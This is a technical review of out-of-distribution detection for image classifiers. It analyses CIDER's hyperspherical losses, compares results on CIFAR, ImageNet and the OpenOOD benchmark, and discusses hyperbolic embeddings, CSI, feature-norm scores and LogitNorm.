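In an example with three classes, the cat prototype has a cosine of 0.6 with the dog prototype and 0.1 with the truck prototype, and a cat image lies exactly on the cat prototype. With a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials in the compactness loss are e^10 ≈ 22,026 for cat, e^6 ≈ 403 for dog and e^1 ≈ 2.7 for truck. The loss pushes the image away from each wrong prototype in proportion to that prototype's share of the sum, which is only 1.8% for dog.

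The dispersion loss leaves out the cat prototype's cosine with itself, so the sum for cat contains only 403 and 2.7, and dog's share is 99%. If training moves the dog prototype to a right angle from cat, dog's share in the compactness loss drops below 0.005%, and separating the two further would barely reduce that loss. In the dispersion loss, the shares still add up to 100%, now with 27% for dog and 73% for truck, so most of the pressure shifts to the truck prototype. The dispersion loss keeps pushing the prototypes apart until they are spread so evenly that the forces on each one balance.

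The loss values show the same contrast. In the earlier example of ten equally spaced classes, moving the classes farther apart could lower SupCon's loss by only about 0.005, whereas moving ten prototypes from 75.5 degrees apart to the greatest possible separation lowers the dispersion loss by 3.6.

The dispersion loss has the same form as Wang and Isola's uniformity term, with class prototypes in place of images. CIDER depends much less on the batch than SupCon does, because it compares every image with all the prototypes and every prototype with all the others, however small the batch is.

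### How a loss on prototypes changes the network

CIDER's prototypes are running averages of embeddings, whereas a cosine classifier learns its class weights by gradient descent. The dispersion loss can still train the network because step 3 adds the current batch's embeddings, multiplied by factors that depend on α, to the prototypes before the losses are computed. The gradient passes through these embeddings to the projection head and the encoder, which then move the embeddings of images from neighbouring classes in different directions. Embeddings from earlier batches enter the loss as constants, so a loss that contained only those would have no effect on the network.

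The value of α determines how much of each prototype comes from the current batch. A CIFAR-100 batch has 1,024 views, about ten per class. Ignoring the rescaling, ten updates at α = 0.95 leave an old prototype with 0.95^10, or about 60%, of its weight, and the batch supplies the other 40%. At α = 0.5 the batch supplies 99.9%, half of it from the last view alone. A smaller α therefore gives the dispersion loss more influence on the network but makes the prototypes noisier. A CIFAR-10 batch has about a hundred views per class, so it replaces nearly the whole prototype even at α = 0.95.

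This may explain why α mattered so much on CIFAR-100. In the first version of the paper, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.5 reduced the average FPR95 from 55.3% to 44.7%. Changing the weight λ_c from 2 to 1 at α = 0.95 had a smaller effect, giving an FPR95 of 50.8%. Ming and colleagues compared these values on the same five OOD datasets they used for their main results, so the best figures benefit from information a developer would not have.

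### Compactness, dispersion and separability in degrees

Ming and colleagues measure the arrangement of the classes with two averages. Dispersion is the average cosine between the prototypes of different classes:

Dispersion = (1/(C(C−1))) Σ_(i≠j) μ_i · μ_j

Compactness is the average cosine between an image and the prototype of its own class. The CIDER paper converts compactness and dispersion into angles, so a larger dispersion means more distant classes and a smaller compactness means tighter classes.

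A third measure, separability, is the average angle between an OOD image and its nearest prototype, minus the same average for ID images. The table gives all three measures for the CIFAR-10 test set, along with half the dispersion, which is the distance from each of two prototypes to the point midway between them.

| Training loss | Dispersion | Midpoint to either prototype | Compactness | Separability, average of five OOD sets |
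| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 33.6° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 37.8° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 43.8° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The midpoint represents an unfamiliar image that shares its features equally with two known classes, such as a fox that resembles both a cat and a dog. A detector that accepted everything within 40 degrees of a prototype would accept this image under SupCon and flag it under CIDER. Compactness hardly differs between the two methods, so the extra room comes from moving the classes apart. But the dispersion is an average over 45 pairs of classes. A fox image is most likely to fall between cat and dog, and two classes that similar may be much closer together than the average.

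SupCon's separability of 29.86 degrees is the difference between two average distances from class prototypes, not the angle between ID and OOD images. The images may lie in different directions from a prototype. For example, an ID image 22 degrees from a prototype and an OOD image 52 degrees from it differ by 30 degrees in this measure, but the angle between the two images can be anything from 30 to 74 degrees.

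In the same figures, adding separability to compactness puts the average OOD image roughly 52 degrees from its nearest prototype under SupCon and 64 degrees under CIDER, well beyond the midpoint in both cases. The typical OOD test image is therefore easier to detect than the fox between cat and dog. Images this far from every prototype must either resemble several classes at once or have features that no class prototype contains.

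### How far apart prototypes can be

Prototypes cannot all point in opposite directions. The squared length of the sum of C unit vectors is

‖Σ_i μ_i‖² = C + Σ_(i≠j) μ_i · μ_j

The squared length of the sum of the C unit-length prototypes can't be negative, so the average cosine between different prototypes is at least −1/(C−1). The largest possible dispersion is therefore arccos(−1/(C−1)), which is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three, 96.4 for ten and 90.6 for a hundred. If every pair has this angle, the prototypes form the corners of a regular simplex, a shape that extends the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron to more dimensions. A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions, so CIDER's 128 dimensions are enough for up to 129 classes.

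Zou and colleagues prove an equivalent bound on the squared distances between prototypes. Any set of prototypes that sums to zero reaches this bound, although they state that only the simplex does. For example, four prototypes split evenly between two opposite poles have the largest possible average squared distance, even though the two classes at each pole have identical prototypes.

CIDER's dispersion loss doesn't have this flaw, because the closest prototypes dominate its sums of exponentials. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents, so L_dis is at least −1/((C−1)τ), and only the simplex attains this value. Zou and colleagues object that CIDER cannot guarantee reaching the maximum separation and may end in a local optimum. The measured angle of 87.5 degrees between CIDER's prototypes gives this objection some support, since it is 8.9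 degrees below the limit for ten classes.

Ten directions drawn at random on the sphere have an expected average pairwise cosine of zero, which corresponds to 90 degrees, slightly more than CIDER reached. Training for classification leaves related classes close together, and CIDER removes most of this closeness. For a hundred classes, the angles between prototypes in a perfect simplex are only 0.6 degrees wider than the average for random directions.

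### A large gain on CIFAR-100

With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.89% over five OOD datasets, compared with 60.22% for KNN+ and 67.16% for SSD+. In the abstract of the final paper, Ming and colleagues report the 13.33-point difference from KNN+ as an improvement over "the latest rival". The abstract on the preprint server's page gives 19.36%, which does not match the final results. A network trained with cross-entropy and SimCLR's loss together did slightly better than KNN+ on this measure, with an FPR95 of 59.62%.

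Ming and colleagues repeated CIDER training three times. The table compares the FPR95 of these runs with that of SSD+ and gives the standard deviations for the CIDER runs.

| OOD images | SSD+ | CIDER, three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 31.2 | 23.7 ± 2.3 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 77.7 | 79.4 ± 1.8 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 79.4 | 22.0 ± 5.1 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 80.9 | 62.2 ± 8.5 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 45.0 ± 6.0 |
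| Average | 67.2 | 46.5 ± 2.0 |

The average improvement is about ten times the standard deviation of CIDER's average, so random variation in training does not explain it. But LSUN alone accounts for more than half of the improvement, and on Places365 CIDER did no better than SSD+. Both datasets contain photographs of scenes, so their subject matter can't explain why CIDER wrongly accepted 22% of LSUN images and 79% of Places365 images. The way the images were cropped or resized may be part of the reason. Techapanurak and colleagues had already found black frames in a widely used version of LSUN.

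AUROC rose from 85.9% for SSD+ to 87.7% for CIDER, a much smaller improvement than in FPR95. On Places365, AUROC fell from 79.9% to an average of 73.0% over the three runs.

CIDER, SSD+ and KNN+ all trained for 500 epochs with the same batch size, learning rate and temperature, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. The ordinary cross-entropy networks in the comparison trained for 200 epochs.

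### A near-tie on CIFAR-10

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the three methods performed almost equally well. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| OOD images | SSD+ | KNN+ | CIDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.89 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 22.05 | 23.05 | 23.88 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 10.56 | 7.89 | 5.45 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 28.44 | 24.56 | 20.21 |
| Textures | 9.27 | 10.11 | 12.33 |
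| Average | 14.56 | 13.66 | 12.95 |

CIDER has the lowest average of the three methods but the worst result on three of the five datasets. Over three runs, its average was 12.57% with a standard deviation of 1.31 points, which is larger than its lead over KNN+. The AUROCs are 97.4% for SSD+, 97.2% for KNN+ and 97.3% for CIDER.

On CIFAR-10, CIDER raised separability by 12.7 degrees, or 42%, compared with SSD+, but lowered FPR95 by only 1.6 points. Separability compares averages, whereas FPR95 depends on the ID images farthest from the training data and the OOD images nearest to it. For example, moving a texture image from 55 to 70 degrees away raises the average but doesn't change any decision, because the detector would already have flagged the image at 55.

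CIDER's advantage was larger with small batches. When Ming and colleagues trained a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch, SSD+ had an average FPR95 of 22.2% and CIDER 10.0%, both using the Mahalanobis distance. This fits the argument that SupCon, unlike CIDER, needs many images to compare, but the network changed along with the batch size. When they changed only the batch size in a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, CIDER did better than SupCon at every size they tried.

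### Near-OOD images

The first version of the paper also tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, in both directions, using the Mahalanobis distance for every network. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training | ID: CIFAR-10, OOD: CIFAR-100 | ID: CIFAR-100, OOD: CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| CSI | 91.2 | 70.7 |
| SSD+ | 91.7 | 75.7 |
| CIDER | 93.0 | 77.0 |

The abstract of that version emphasises a gain of 14.2 points over cross-entropy on the harder task, shown in the right-hand column. Most of this gain comes from contrastive training itself, since SSD+ already gained 12.8 points without a dispersion loss. Using the Mahalanobis distance also puts cross-entropy at a disadvantage here. Sehwag and colleagues had reported 78.0% for the softmax baseline on the same pair of datasets, though with a different network, so CIDER's 77.0% is not clearly better than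 using the classifier's confidence.

### What the dispersion loss contributes

To find out which loss produced the results, Ming and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with and without the dispersion loss. The two versions of the paper support different conclusions. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Training loss | First version, average | First version, Places365 | Final version, average | Final version, Places365 |
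| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compactness only | 83.56 | 78.81 | 85.67 | 79.63 |
| Compactness and dispersion | 88.14 | 79.08 | 87.67 | 73.43 |

In the first version, the dispersion loss raised the average by 4.6 points and helped on all five datasets. In the final version, it raised the average by 2.0 points and lowered performance on Places365 by 6.2. Repeated CIDER runs varied by about one point in the average and almost four on Places365, so both the gain and the drop could be partly chance. If they are real, spreading the prototypes improves detection of most OOD images but worsens it for one kind of scene photograph.

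The dispersion loss cannot replace the compactness loss. In the first version, a network trained with dispersion alone had an average AUROC of 51.3%, close to chance, and classified only 2% of the ID images correctly. The loss moves the class averages apart but does not hold the images of each class together.

Ming and colleagues also compare CIDER with ProxyAnchor, a loss from image retrieval that learns its prototypes by gradient descent and has no term for spreading them apart. ProxyAnchor's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 34.0%, compared with 12.95% for CIDER, and they attribute the difference to dispersion. Dispersion is unlikely to be the main reason, because KNN+ and SSD+ also lack such a term and both came within two percentage points of CIDER.

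Adding both of CIDER's losses to ordinary cross-entropy raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 75.3% to 86.3%. The detection score also changed between these two results, because the 75.3% comes from the softmax baseline. With the Mahalanobis distance, the cross-entropy network reached 79.5%, which leaves a gain of 6.8 points for the added losses. Adding the losses to SupCon also improved detection at every batch size, but CIDER alone did best with 512 or more images per batch.

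### Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100

Training for 500 epochs from random weights takes a lot of computation on large photographs, so Ming and colleagues tested whether CIDER could improve an existing network. They took a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset with a hundred classes. They updated only the last of its four residual blocks and a new projection head. Fine-tuning with CIDER gave better results than fine-tuning with SupCon on every OOD dataset when both networks used the nearest-neighbour score.

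Ten epochs were thus enough for the choice of loss to make a difference. The experiment is less informative about classes absent from a network's training data, because the frozen blocks had been trained on all of ImageNet, including the 900 classes outside the subset. If an OOD image resembled one of those classes, the frozen blocks would already have been trained on similar images, even though the new classifier had not.

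## Retests on a common benchmark, 2023–2026

Ming and colleagues tested the final version of CIDER on house numbers, textures and scenes, but other developers chose different test images, networks and training lengths. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than a hundred papers and found no consistent choice of OOD images, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tests about 40 methods under shared conditions. CIDER beat plain softmax confidence on the benchmark's far-OOD images, but did worse on near-OOD images whenever the classifier had a hundred or more classes.

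### What OpenOOD v1.5 standardised

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, had already divided the OOD datasets into near and far and removed images that show a class the classifier was trained on. It removed 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 2,502 for CIFAR-100 classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues made the near-OOD test for ImageNet harder in version 1.5. The 2022 version classed iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as near-OOD. Version 1.5 classes it as far-OOD and instead uses SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain many classes that closely resemble the training classes. The benchmark separates near-OOD from far-OOD by either image content or detection difficulty, so "near-OOD" partly means "difficult for existing detectors". Zhang and colleagues also left out the resized copies of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet,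 because resizing left artefacts that make detection trivial.

Many developers had tuned their methods on the test images. Version 1.5 therefore provides separate validation data, consisting of ID images held out from the test set and OOD images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets.

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the standard network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. Zhang and colleagues used each method's official settings where they could and trained every method three times. Repeated runs on ImageNet-1K, the full set of a thousand classes, would have taken too much computation. For that dataset, they used published ResNet-50 networks where possible and otherwise fine-tuned a standard one for 30 epochs.

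### Better on far-OOD images, worse on near-OOD images

Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC, in percent. As before, KNN uses a network trained with cross-entropy. LogitNorm trains on logit vectors divided by their length. The last row gives the best post-hoc result for each number separately.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
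| Softmax confidence | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| CIDER | 90.71 / 94.71 | 73.10 / 80.49 | 80.58 / 90.66 | 68.97 / 92.18 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 / 96.74 | 78.47 / 81.53 | 82.66 / 93.04 | 74.62 / 91.54 |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.12 / 95.51 | 77.15 / 85.67 | 77.28 / 92.33 | 70.77 / 85.51 |
| Best post-hoc method | 90.64 / 93.48 | 81.05 / 82.92 | 83.69 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

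CIDER has a higher far-OOD AUROC than softmax confidence on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 7.0 points. Its near-OOD AUROC is 2.7 points higher on CIFAR-10, but lower on CIFAR-100 (by 7.2 points), ImageNet-200 (2.8) and ImageNet-1K (7.1). The CIFAR-100 difference is too large to be chance, since the standard deviation across CIDER's three runs was 0.4 points. The ImageNet-200 difference is less certain because the standard deviation there was 1.75.

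The best post-hoc method varies by column. On ImageNet-1K, ASH is best for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. It sets most activations in a late layer to zero. On CIFAR-100, using the largest logit as the score works best for near-OOD images.

Other training methods share CIDER's problem. The benchmark includes ten that use no outlier images. On near-OOD images, softmax confidence beat eight of the ten with CIFAR-100, all nine that have results with ImageNet-200, and five of the seven with ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods may need larger networks or longer training when there are many classes. That would not by itself explain why CIDER did worse than most of them. Its near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K was the lowest of the seven.

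### How much comes from the score

CIDER trains the network differently from the softmax baseline and also scores images differently, by their nearest neighbours. KNN uses the same kind of score on an ordinary network, so comparing the three methods roughly separates the effect of training from the effect of scoring. The table gives changes in near-OOD AUROC, in points.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
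| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From softmax confidence to KNN, on an ordinary network | +2.61 | −0.09 | −1.77 | −4.92 |
| From KNN on an ordinary network to CIDER | +0.07 | −7.08 | −0.99 | −2.13 |
| Total | +2.68 | −7.17 | −2.76 | −7.05 |

The nearest-neighbour score accounts for almost all of CIDER's near-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 and most of its drop on the two ImageNet benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is the only benchmark where the training accounts for nearly all of the drop.

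Distance may do worse than confidence on near-OOD images partly because many of them resemble two known classes at once. An image with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to each of two class prototypes is close to both, so a distance score tends to accept it. The two classes get equal softmax probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%, and a confidence score tends to flag the image. Far-OOD images are more often distant from every class, which favours the distance score. This explanation is conjecture, because the benchmark does not measure where the images lie in the embedding space.

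The nearest-neighbour score also takes longer to compute. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that several, including KNN and CIDER, could take orders of magnitude longer than a plain forward pass. Sun and colleagues had avoided most of this extra time by storing only 1% of the training images.

### Networks, training length and the hyperbolic comparison

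Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs, whereas OpenOOD's default is a smaller ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. CIDER may have lost because it had too little training in the retest. Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes partly tested this in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) by applying the nearest-neighbour score to publicly available CIFAR-100 networks trained with CIDER and with PALM, a later method that gives each class several prototypes. Their ordinary classifier was a ResNet-34 trained for 200 epochs. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD images, in percent.

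| Training | Score | Near-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier | Softmax confidence | 77.48 |
| Ordinary classifier | KNN | 78.45 |
| Ordinary classifier | GEN, a form of softmax entropy | 79.08 |
| CIDER | KNN | 75.43 |
| PALM | KNN | 78.96 |
| Hyperbolic prototypes | KNN | 78.50 |

CIDER trails softmax confidence by 2.1 points of AUROC in this retest, compared with 7.2 in OpenOOD. The gap is smaller because CIDER's AUROC is 2.3 points higher and the softmax baseline's is 2.8 points lower. Differences in network and training therefore seem to explain some of the shortfall on CIFAR-100, but CIDER remains below an ordinary classifier under either score. PALM did not have this shortfall, so placing embeddings on a hypersphere does not by itself cause poor near-OOD detection.

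More elaborate training doesn't reliably help detection either. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) compares two generations of ImageNet-1K networks from the software library Torchvision. The newer networks, which had more elaborate training, classify more accurately but are worse at detecting OOD images.

Kasarla and colleagues' own method replaces the sphere with a Poincaré ball, the inside of a ball of radius one with a special measure of distance:

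d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) )

The denominator approaches zero near the edge, so distances there become very large. On a line through the centre, the points at 0 and 0.1 are 0.20 apart by this measure, while the points at 0.85 and 0.95 are 1.15 apart. The ball therefore has room for a branching tree of classes, with general categories near the centre and specific ones towards the edge.

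Before training the network, Kasarla and colleagues fix a prototype for every class so that distances between prototypes match distances in a class hierarchy. For CIFAR-100, the hierarchy groups the hundred classes into broader categories. An added term keeps all categories at the same level of the hierarchy equally far from the centre of the ball. Training then applies cross-entropy to the negative distances between an image's embedding and the prototypes. Unlike hyperspherical methods, this method keeps the embedding's distance from the centre, so an image that matches no class can end up near the centre.

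The hyperbolic network did best on far-OOD images, with an AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 87.8% for PALM and 86.2% for CIDER. The evidence for its advantage on near-OOD images is weaker. Kasarla and colleagues tested 13 scores on both the ordinary and the hyperbolic CIFAR-100 network, and the hyperbolic network had the lower near-OOD AUROC with five of them. The highest near-OOD AUROC came from GEN on the ordinary classifier. The gain was clearer with a hundred ImageNet classes, where the best near-OOD AUROC rose from 84.6% to 87.9%.

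CIDER's dispersion loss pushes all classes apart, whereas Kasarla and colleagues deliberately place related classes close together. Their network detected near-OOD images 3 points better than CIDER. Near-OOD detection evidently doesn't require wide separation between every pair of classes, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to show that such separation is harmful.

### The choice of OOD images and the tuning

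None of the five OOD datasets in CIDER's main experiments counts as near-OOD, so its shortfall on near-OOD images was easy to miss. An early sign was that the first version of CIDER did not clearly beat softmax confidence at detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier. In OpenOOD, CIDER keeps its advantage over softmax confidence on far-OOD images but loses to it on near-OOD images. The choice of images cannot explain that loss, because both methods are tested on the same images.

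The softmax baseline has no settings to tune, so tuning cannot have favoured it. Tuning may have helped some of the other post-hoc methods, whose settings Zhang and colleagues chose by AUROC on the validation data. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) reports that the OOD validation images for both CIFAR benchmarks come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies near-OOD test images from other classes.

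CIDER may have suffered from settings chosen for far-OOD detection. Ming and colleagues compared values of α, which controls how quickly the prototypes move, on far-OOD images, and the choice greatly affected results on CIFAR-100. Another value, or a weaker dispersion loss, might improve near-OOD detection, but testing this would require repeating the search with near-OOD validation images.

### Do compact classes absorb similar unknown ones?

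CIDER trains the network to give all images of a class the same direction. The network must then ignore features that vary within the class, and some of these may distinguish the class from a similar unknown one. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, while the trucks in CIFAR-10 are larger and count as OOD. A network that has learned to ignore differences in size and shape among pickups may give a larger truck nearly the same direction. More classes also create more chances for an unknown object to closely match one.

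Genç and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of several losses under OpenOOD's protocol. Their prototype loss classifies an image by its squared distance to learned prototypes and adds a term that pulls the image towards its own prototype. This is not a hyperspherical method, because it does not normalise the embeddings to a fixed length. For both losses, the OOD scores were based on softmax probabilities. Each table cell again gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

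| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype loss | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |

On ImageNet-200, the prototype loss lowered near-OOD AUROC by 2.8 points. That drop is about as large as CIDER's deficit relative to softmax confidence and many times the variation between runs. AUROC also fell more on near-OOD than on far-OOD images, as the compactness explanation predicts. But the term that pulls images together had a weight of only 0.001 on the two larger benchmarks, and Genç and colleagues did not measure how compact the classes became, so the drop could have come from classifying by distance instead.

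PALM's advantage over CIDER fits the same explanation, because several prototypes per class allow more variety within each class. However, *BootOOD* (2025), whose method trains on synthetic outliers and regularises the length of the embeddings, reports its largest gains on near-OOD images and attributes them partly to more compact classes. None of these comparisons tested the explanation directly by measuring near-OOD detection while varying only the strength of the pull towards the prototypes. The idea that making classes compact pulls similar unknown images into them is therefore still a conjecture, though a plausible one for CIFAR-100, where the training rather than the score accounts for the shortfall.

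### Leading methods on the benchmark

OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately for each ID dataset. In the ImageNet-1K ranking that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the top fifteen entries all apply a post-hoc score to a conventionally trained classifier, often one trained with extra image alterations, and none uses hyperspherical training. The top entry combines ASH with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. It reaches 82.2% on near-OOD images, 13 points above CIDER.

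Later methods have scored higher. HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood* lists near-OOD AUROCs of 84.0% for ISH, a training method for the same type of ResNet-50, and 81.4% for SCALE, a post-hoc score from the same paper as ISH.

On smaller images, *RankOOD* (2026) reports the best average near-OOD results among methods that train without outlier images, with an average FPR95 of 44.8%. Outlier Exposure, which trains on real outliers, did better at 34.3%. Zhang and colleagues had found that Outlier Exposure helps mainly when the test images resemble the training outliers, as Tiny ImageNet does here. The CIFAR-10 figure for one older method in *RankOOD* matches OpenOOD's exactly, including the standard deviation, so at least some of the comparison reuses earlier runs and is not an independent retest.

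### Full-spectrum detection

The standard test draws its ID images from the same source as the training data. Full-spectrum detection adds ID images that show the trained classes in a different style or quality, such as drawings or slightly corrupted photographs. If dog is a trained class, a detector should accept a drawing of a dog and still flag a photograph of an animal outside the trained classes.

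Zhang and colleagues found detection much harder when the ID images included changed pictures of known objects. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and that of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. AUROC is an average over ID images, so if the changed images made up half of them, the AUROC on those images would be about 46%. Softmax confidence would then be higher for an unknown object than for a changed picture of a known one more often than not.

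MOS fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It first assigns an image to a group of related classes, then to a class within that group. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from AugMix combined with SHE, a post-hoc score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

Zhang and colleagues do not discuss how CIDER performed, but an older result suggests a risk for cosine-based methods. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the cosine form of Generalized ODIN was better than softmax confidence at flagging sketches of trained classes. In the full-spectrum test, flagging those sketches would be an error, because the detector should accept them.

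Large-scale pretraining looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Govindarajan and colleagues had interpreted the loss of its predecessor, DINO, as a vMF mixture. With a linear classifier added, DINOv2 beat a supervised network of the same architecture in every standard and full-spectrum comparison. The OOD scores came from ordinary softmax probabilities and logits, so the result supports DINOv2's features but does not show that a hyperspherical score would work better with them.

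## What feature length carries and when to remove it, 2020–2026

Most hyperspherical detectors divide every embedding by its length, or feature norm, before scoring it. But familiar images often have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so the length could help detect OOD images. Since 2020, some researchers have used the length as evidence and others have removed it as a source of error. Which works better depends largely on how the network was trained.

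### CSI multiplies cosine by length

*CSI* (contrasting shifted instances; Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) used both the direction and the length of the feature vector. It builds on SimCLR, which pulls together the features of two altered views of the same image. SimCLR leaves out some alterations, such as rotation, because they can make its features worse for classification. CSI uses them as negatives.

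1. They add rotated copies of every training image to the batch and treat each copy as a different image. Training then pushes an upright dog away from the same dog turned upside down.
2. A small additional classifier learns to recognise which rotation each copy received.
3. The total loss is the sum of the contrastive loss and this classifier's loss.

The rotated copies stand in for OOD images. To choose an alteration, Tack and colleagues measured how well a plain SimCLR network could distinguish altered images from originals. Alterations that were easier to distinguish worked better. Contrasting the copies with the originals did not improve the features for classification, but it significantly improved OOD detection.

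The basic OOD score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image x_m by the length of the test embedding:

s(x) = max_m cos(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

Suppose an ID image has a cosine of 0.9 and a length of 10, and so a score of 9.0. An OOD image with the same cosine but a length of 6 scores only 5.4, so length separates two images that cosine alone could not. But an OOD image with a cosine of 0.7 and a length of 14 scores 9.8, so the detector would rate it as more likely to be ID than the actual ID image.

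The full score sums this basic score over all rotations of the test image, after dividing each by the average length of training embeddings under that rotation. It then adds the small classifier's outputs for the correct rotations and averages the result over random views. In one-class tests, where a network trained on one CIFAR-10 class has to flag the other nine, CSI had a mean AUROC of 94.3%, against 90.1% for the best earlier method. On the broader categories of CIFAR-100, the figures were 89.6% and 79.8%. These gains come from the whole method, so they do not show how much the length contributed.

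Tack and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss lengthens in-distribution embeddings because this is an easy way to lower the loss. That cannot be the full explanation, because the loss uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on vector length.

### Length as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed an explanation that applies to ordinary classifiers too. In a ReLU network, each class's logit is a weighted sum of the activations a_i in any hidden layer, with weights that depend on the image. Park and colleagues keep only the signs of these weights, b_(k,i) = +1 or −1, which gives a simpler "hidden" classifier:

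g_k = Σ_i b_(k,i) a_i

Suppose training switches on the units with a positive sign for the correct class and switches off the others. An image might then have activations (3, 0, 2, 0), with signs (+1, −1, +1, −1) for its class. The class's hidden logit is 3 + 2 = 5, which equals the activations' ℓ1 norm, a measure of length that adds absolute values instead of squares. Another class with signs (+1, +1, −1, −1) gets 3 − 2 = 1. Under these conditions, the norm equals the hidden classifier's largest logit, so it should be lower for OOD images whenever that classifier is less confident about them.

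Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of labels to test whether the class labels matter. The feature norm separated OOD images from the training images even when the labels were random, but not when every image had the same label. It also separated OOD images from ID test images, but only if the images sharing a label were related in content. Training the network to distinguish images therefore seems to create the difference in length, and grouping related images under the same label seems to make that difference generalise to ID test images.

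The ℓ1 norm does not measure how many units are inactive. The activations (3, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 2) both add up to 5, although only the first has the selective pattern expected of a familiar image. Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm (NAN) therefore divides the sum by the number of active units, which gives 2.5 for the first vector and 1.25 for the second. The table gives averages in percent.

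| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 norm | 92.4 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 95.2 |
| NAN | 94.9 | 30.1 | 92.3 | 31.6 |

The plain norm was useful on CIFAR-10 but little better than chance on ImageNet, where the number of active units carried most of the information. Haas, Yolland and Rabus object in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023) that Park and colleagues' analysis depends on very long training (800 epochs for a ResNet-18) and an extra network head with a much larger output.

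### LogitNorm removes the reward for length

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, treated length as a cause of overconfidence. Their method, LogitNorm, applies to the vector f of all the logits, which they split into length ‖f‖ and direction f̂. Lengthening f, like lengthening an embedding, raises the prediction's confidence without changing the predicted class.

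Training therefore keeps lengthening the logits of images that the network already classifies correctly. If the direction is held fixed, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to length is

∂L/∂‖f‖ = Σ_i p_i f̂_i − f̂_y

where p_i is the probability of class i and y is the correct class. If y already has the largest logit, the average on the left of the minus sign is smaller than f̂_y. The slope is then negative, and gradient descent can lower the loss without learning anything new about the image.

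LogitNorm divides the logits by their length and a temperature τ before the softmax:

L = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_i exp(f_i / (τ‖f‖)) ]

LogitNorm's loss depends only on the direction of the logit vector f, so its slope with respect to the length of f is zero. If the final layer has no biases, doubling an embedding doubles every logit, so the feature norm doesn't affect the loss. The same is true of a cosine classifier, but LogitNorm leaves the lengths of the class weights free. It needs neither class prototypes nor a vMF model, yet it had a higher AUROC than CIDER in seven of eight comparisons in OpenOOD's tests.

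*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) applies a similar division to already trained classifiers, to help them withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Dividing by the length amounts to giving each image its own temperature, much as Techapanurak and colleagues' network predicts a scale for each image.

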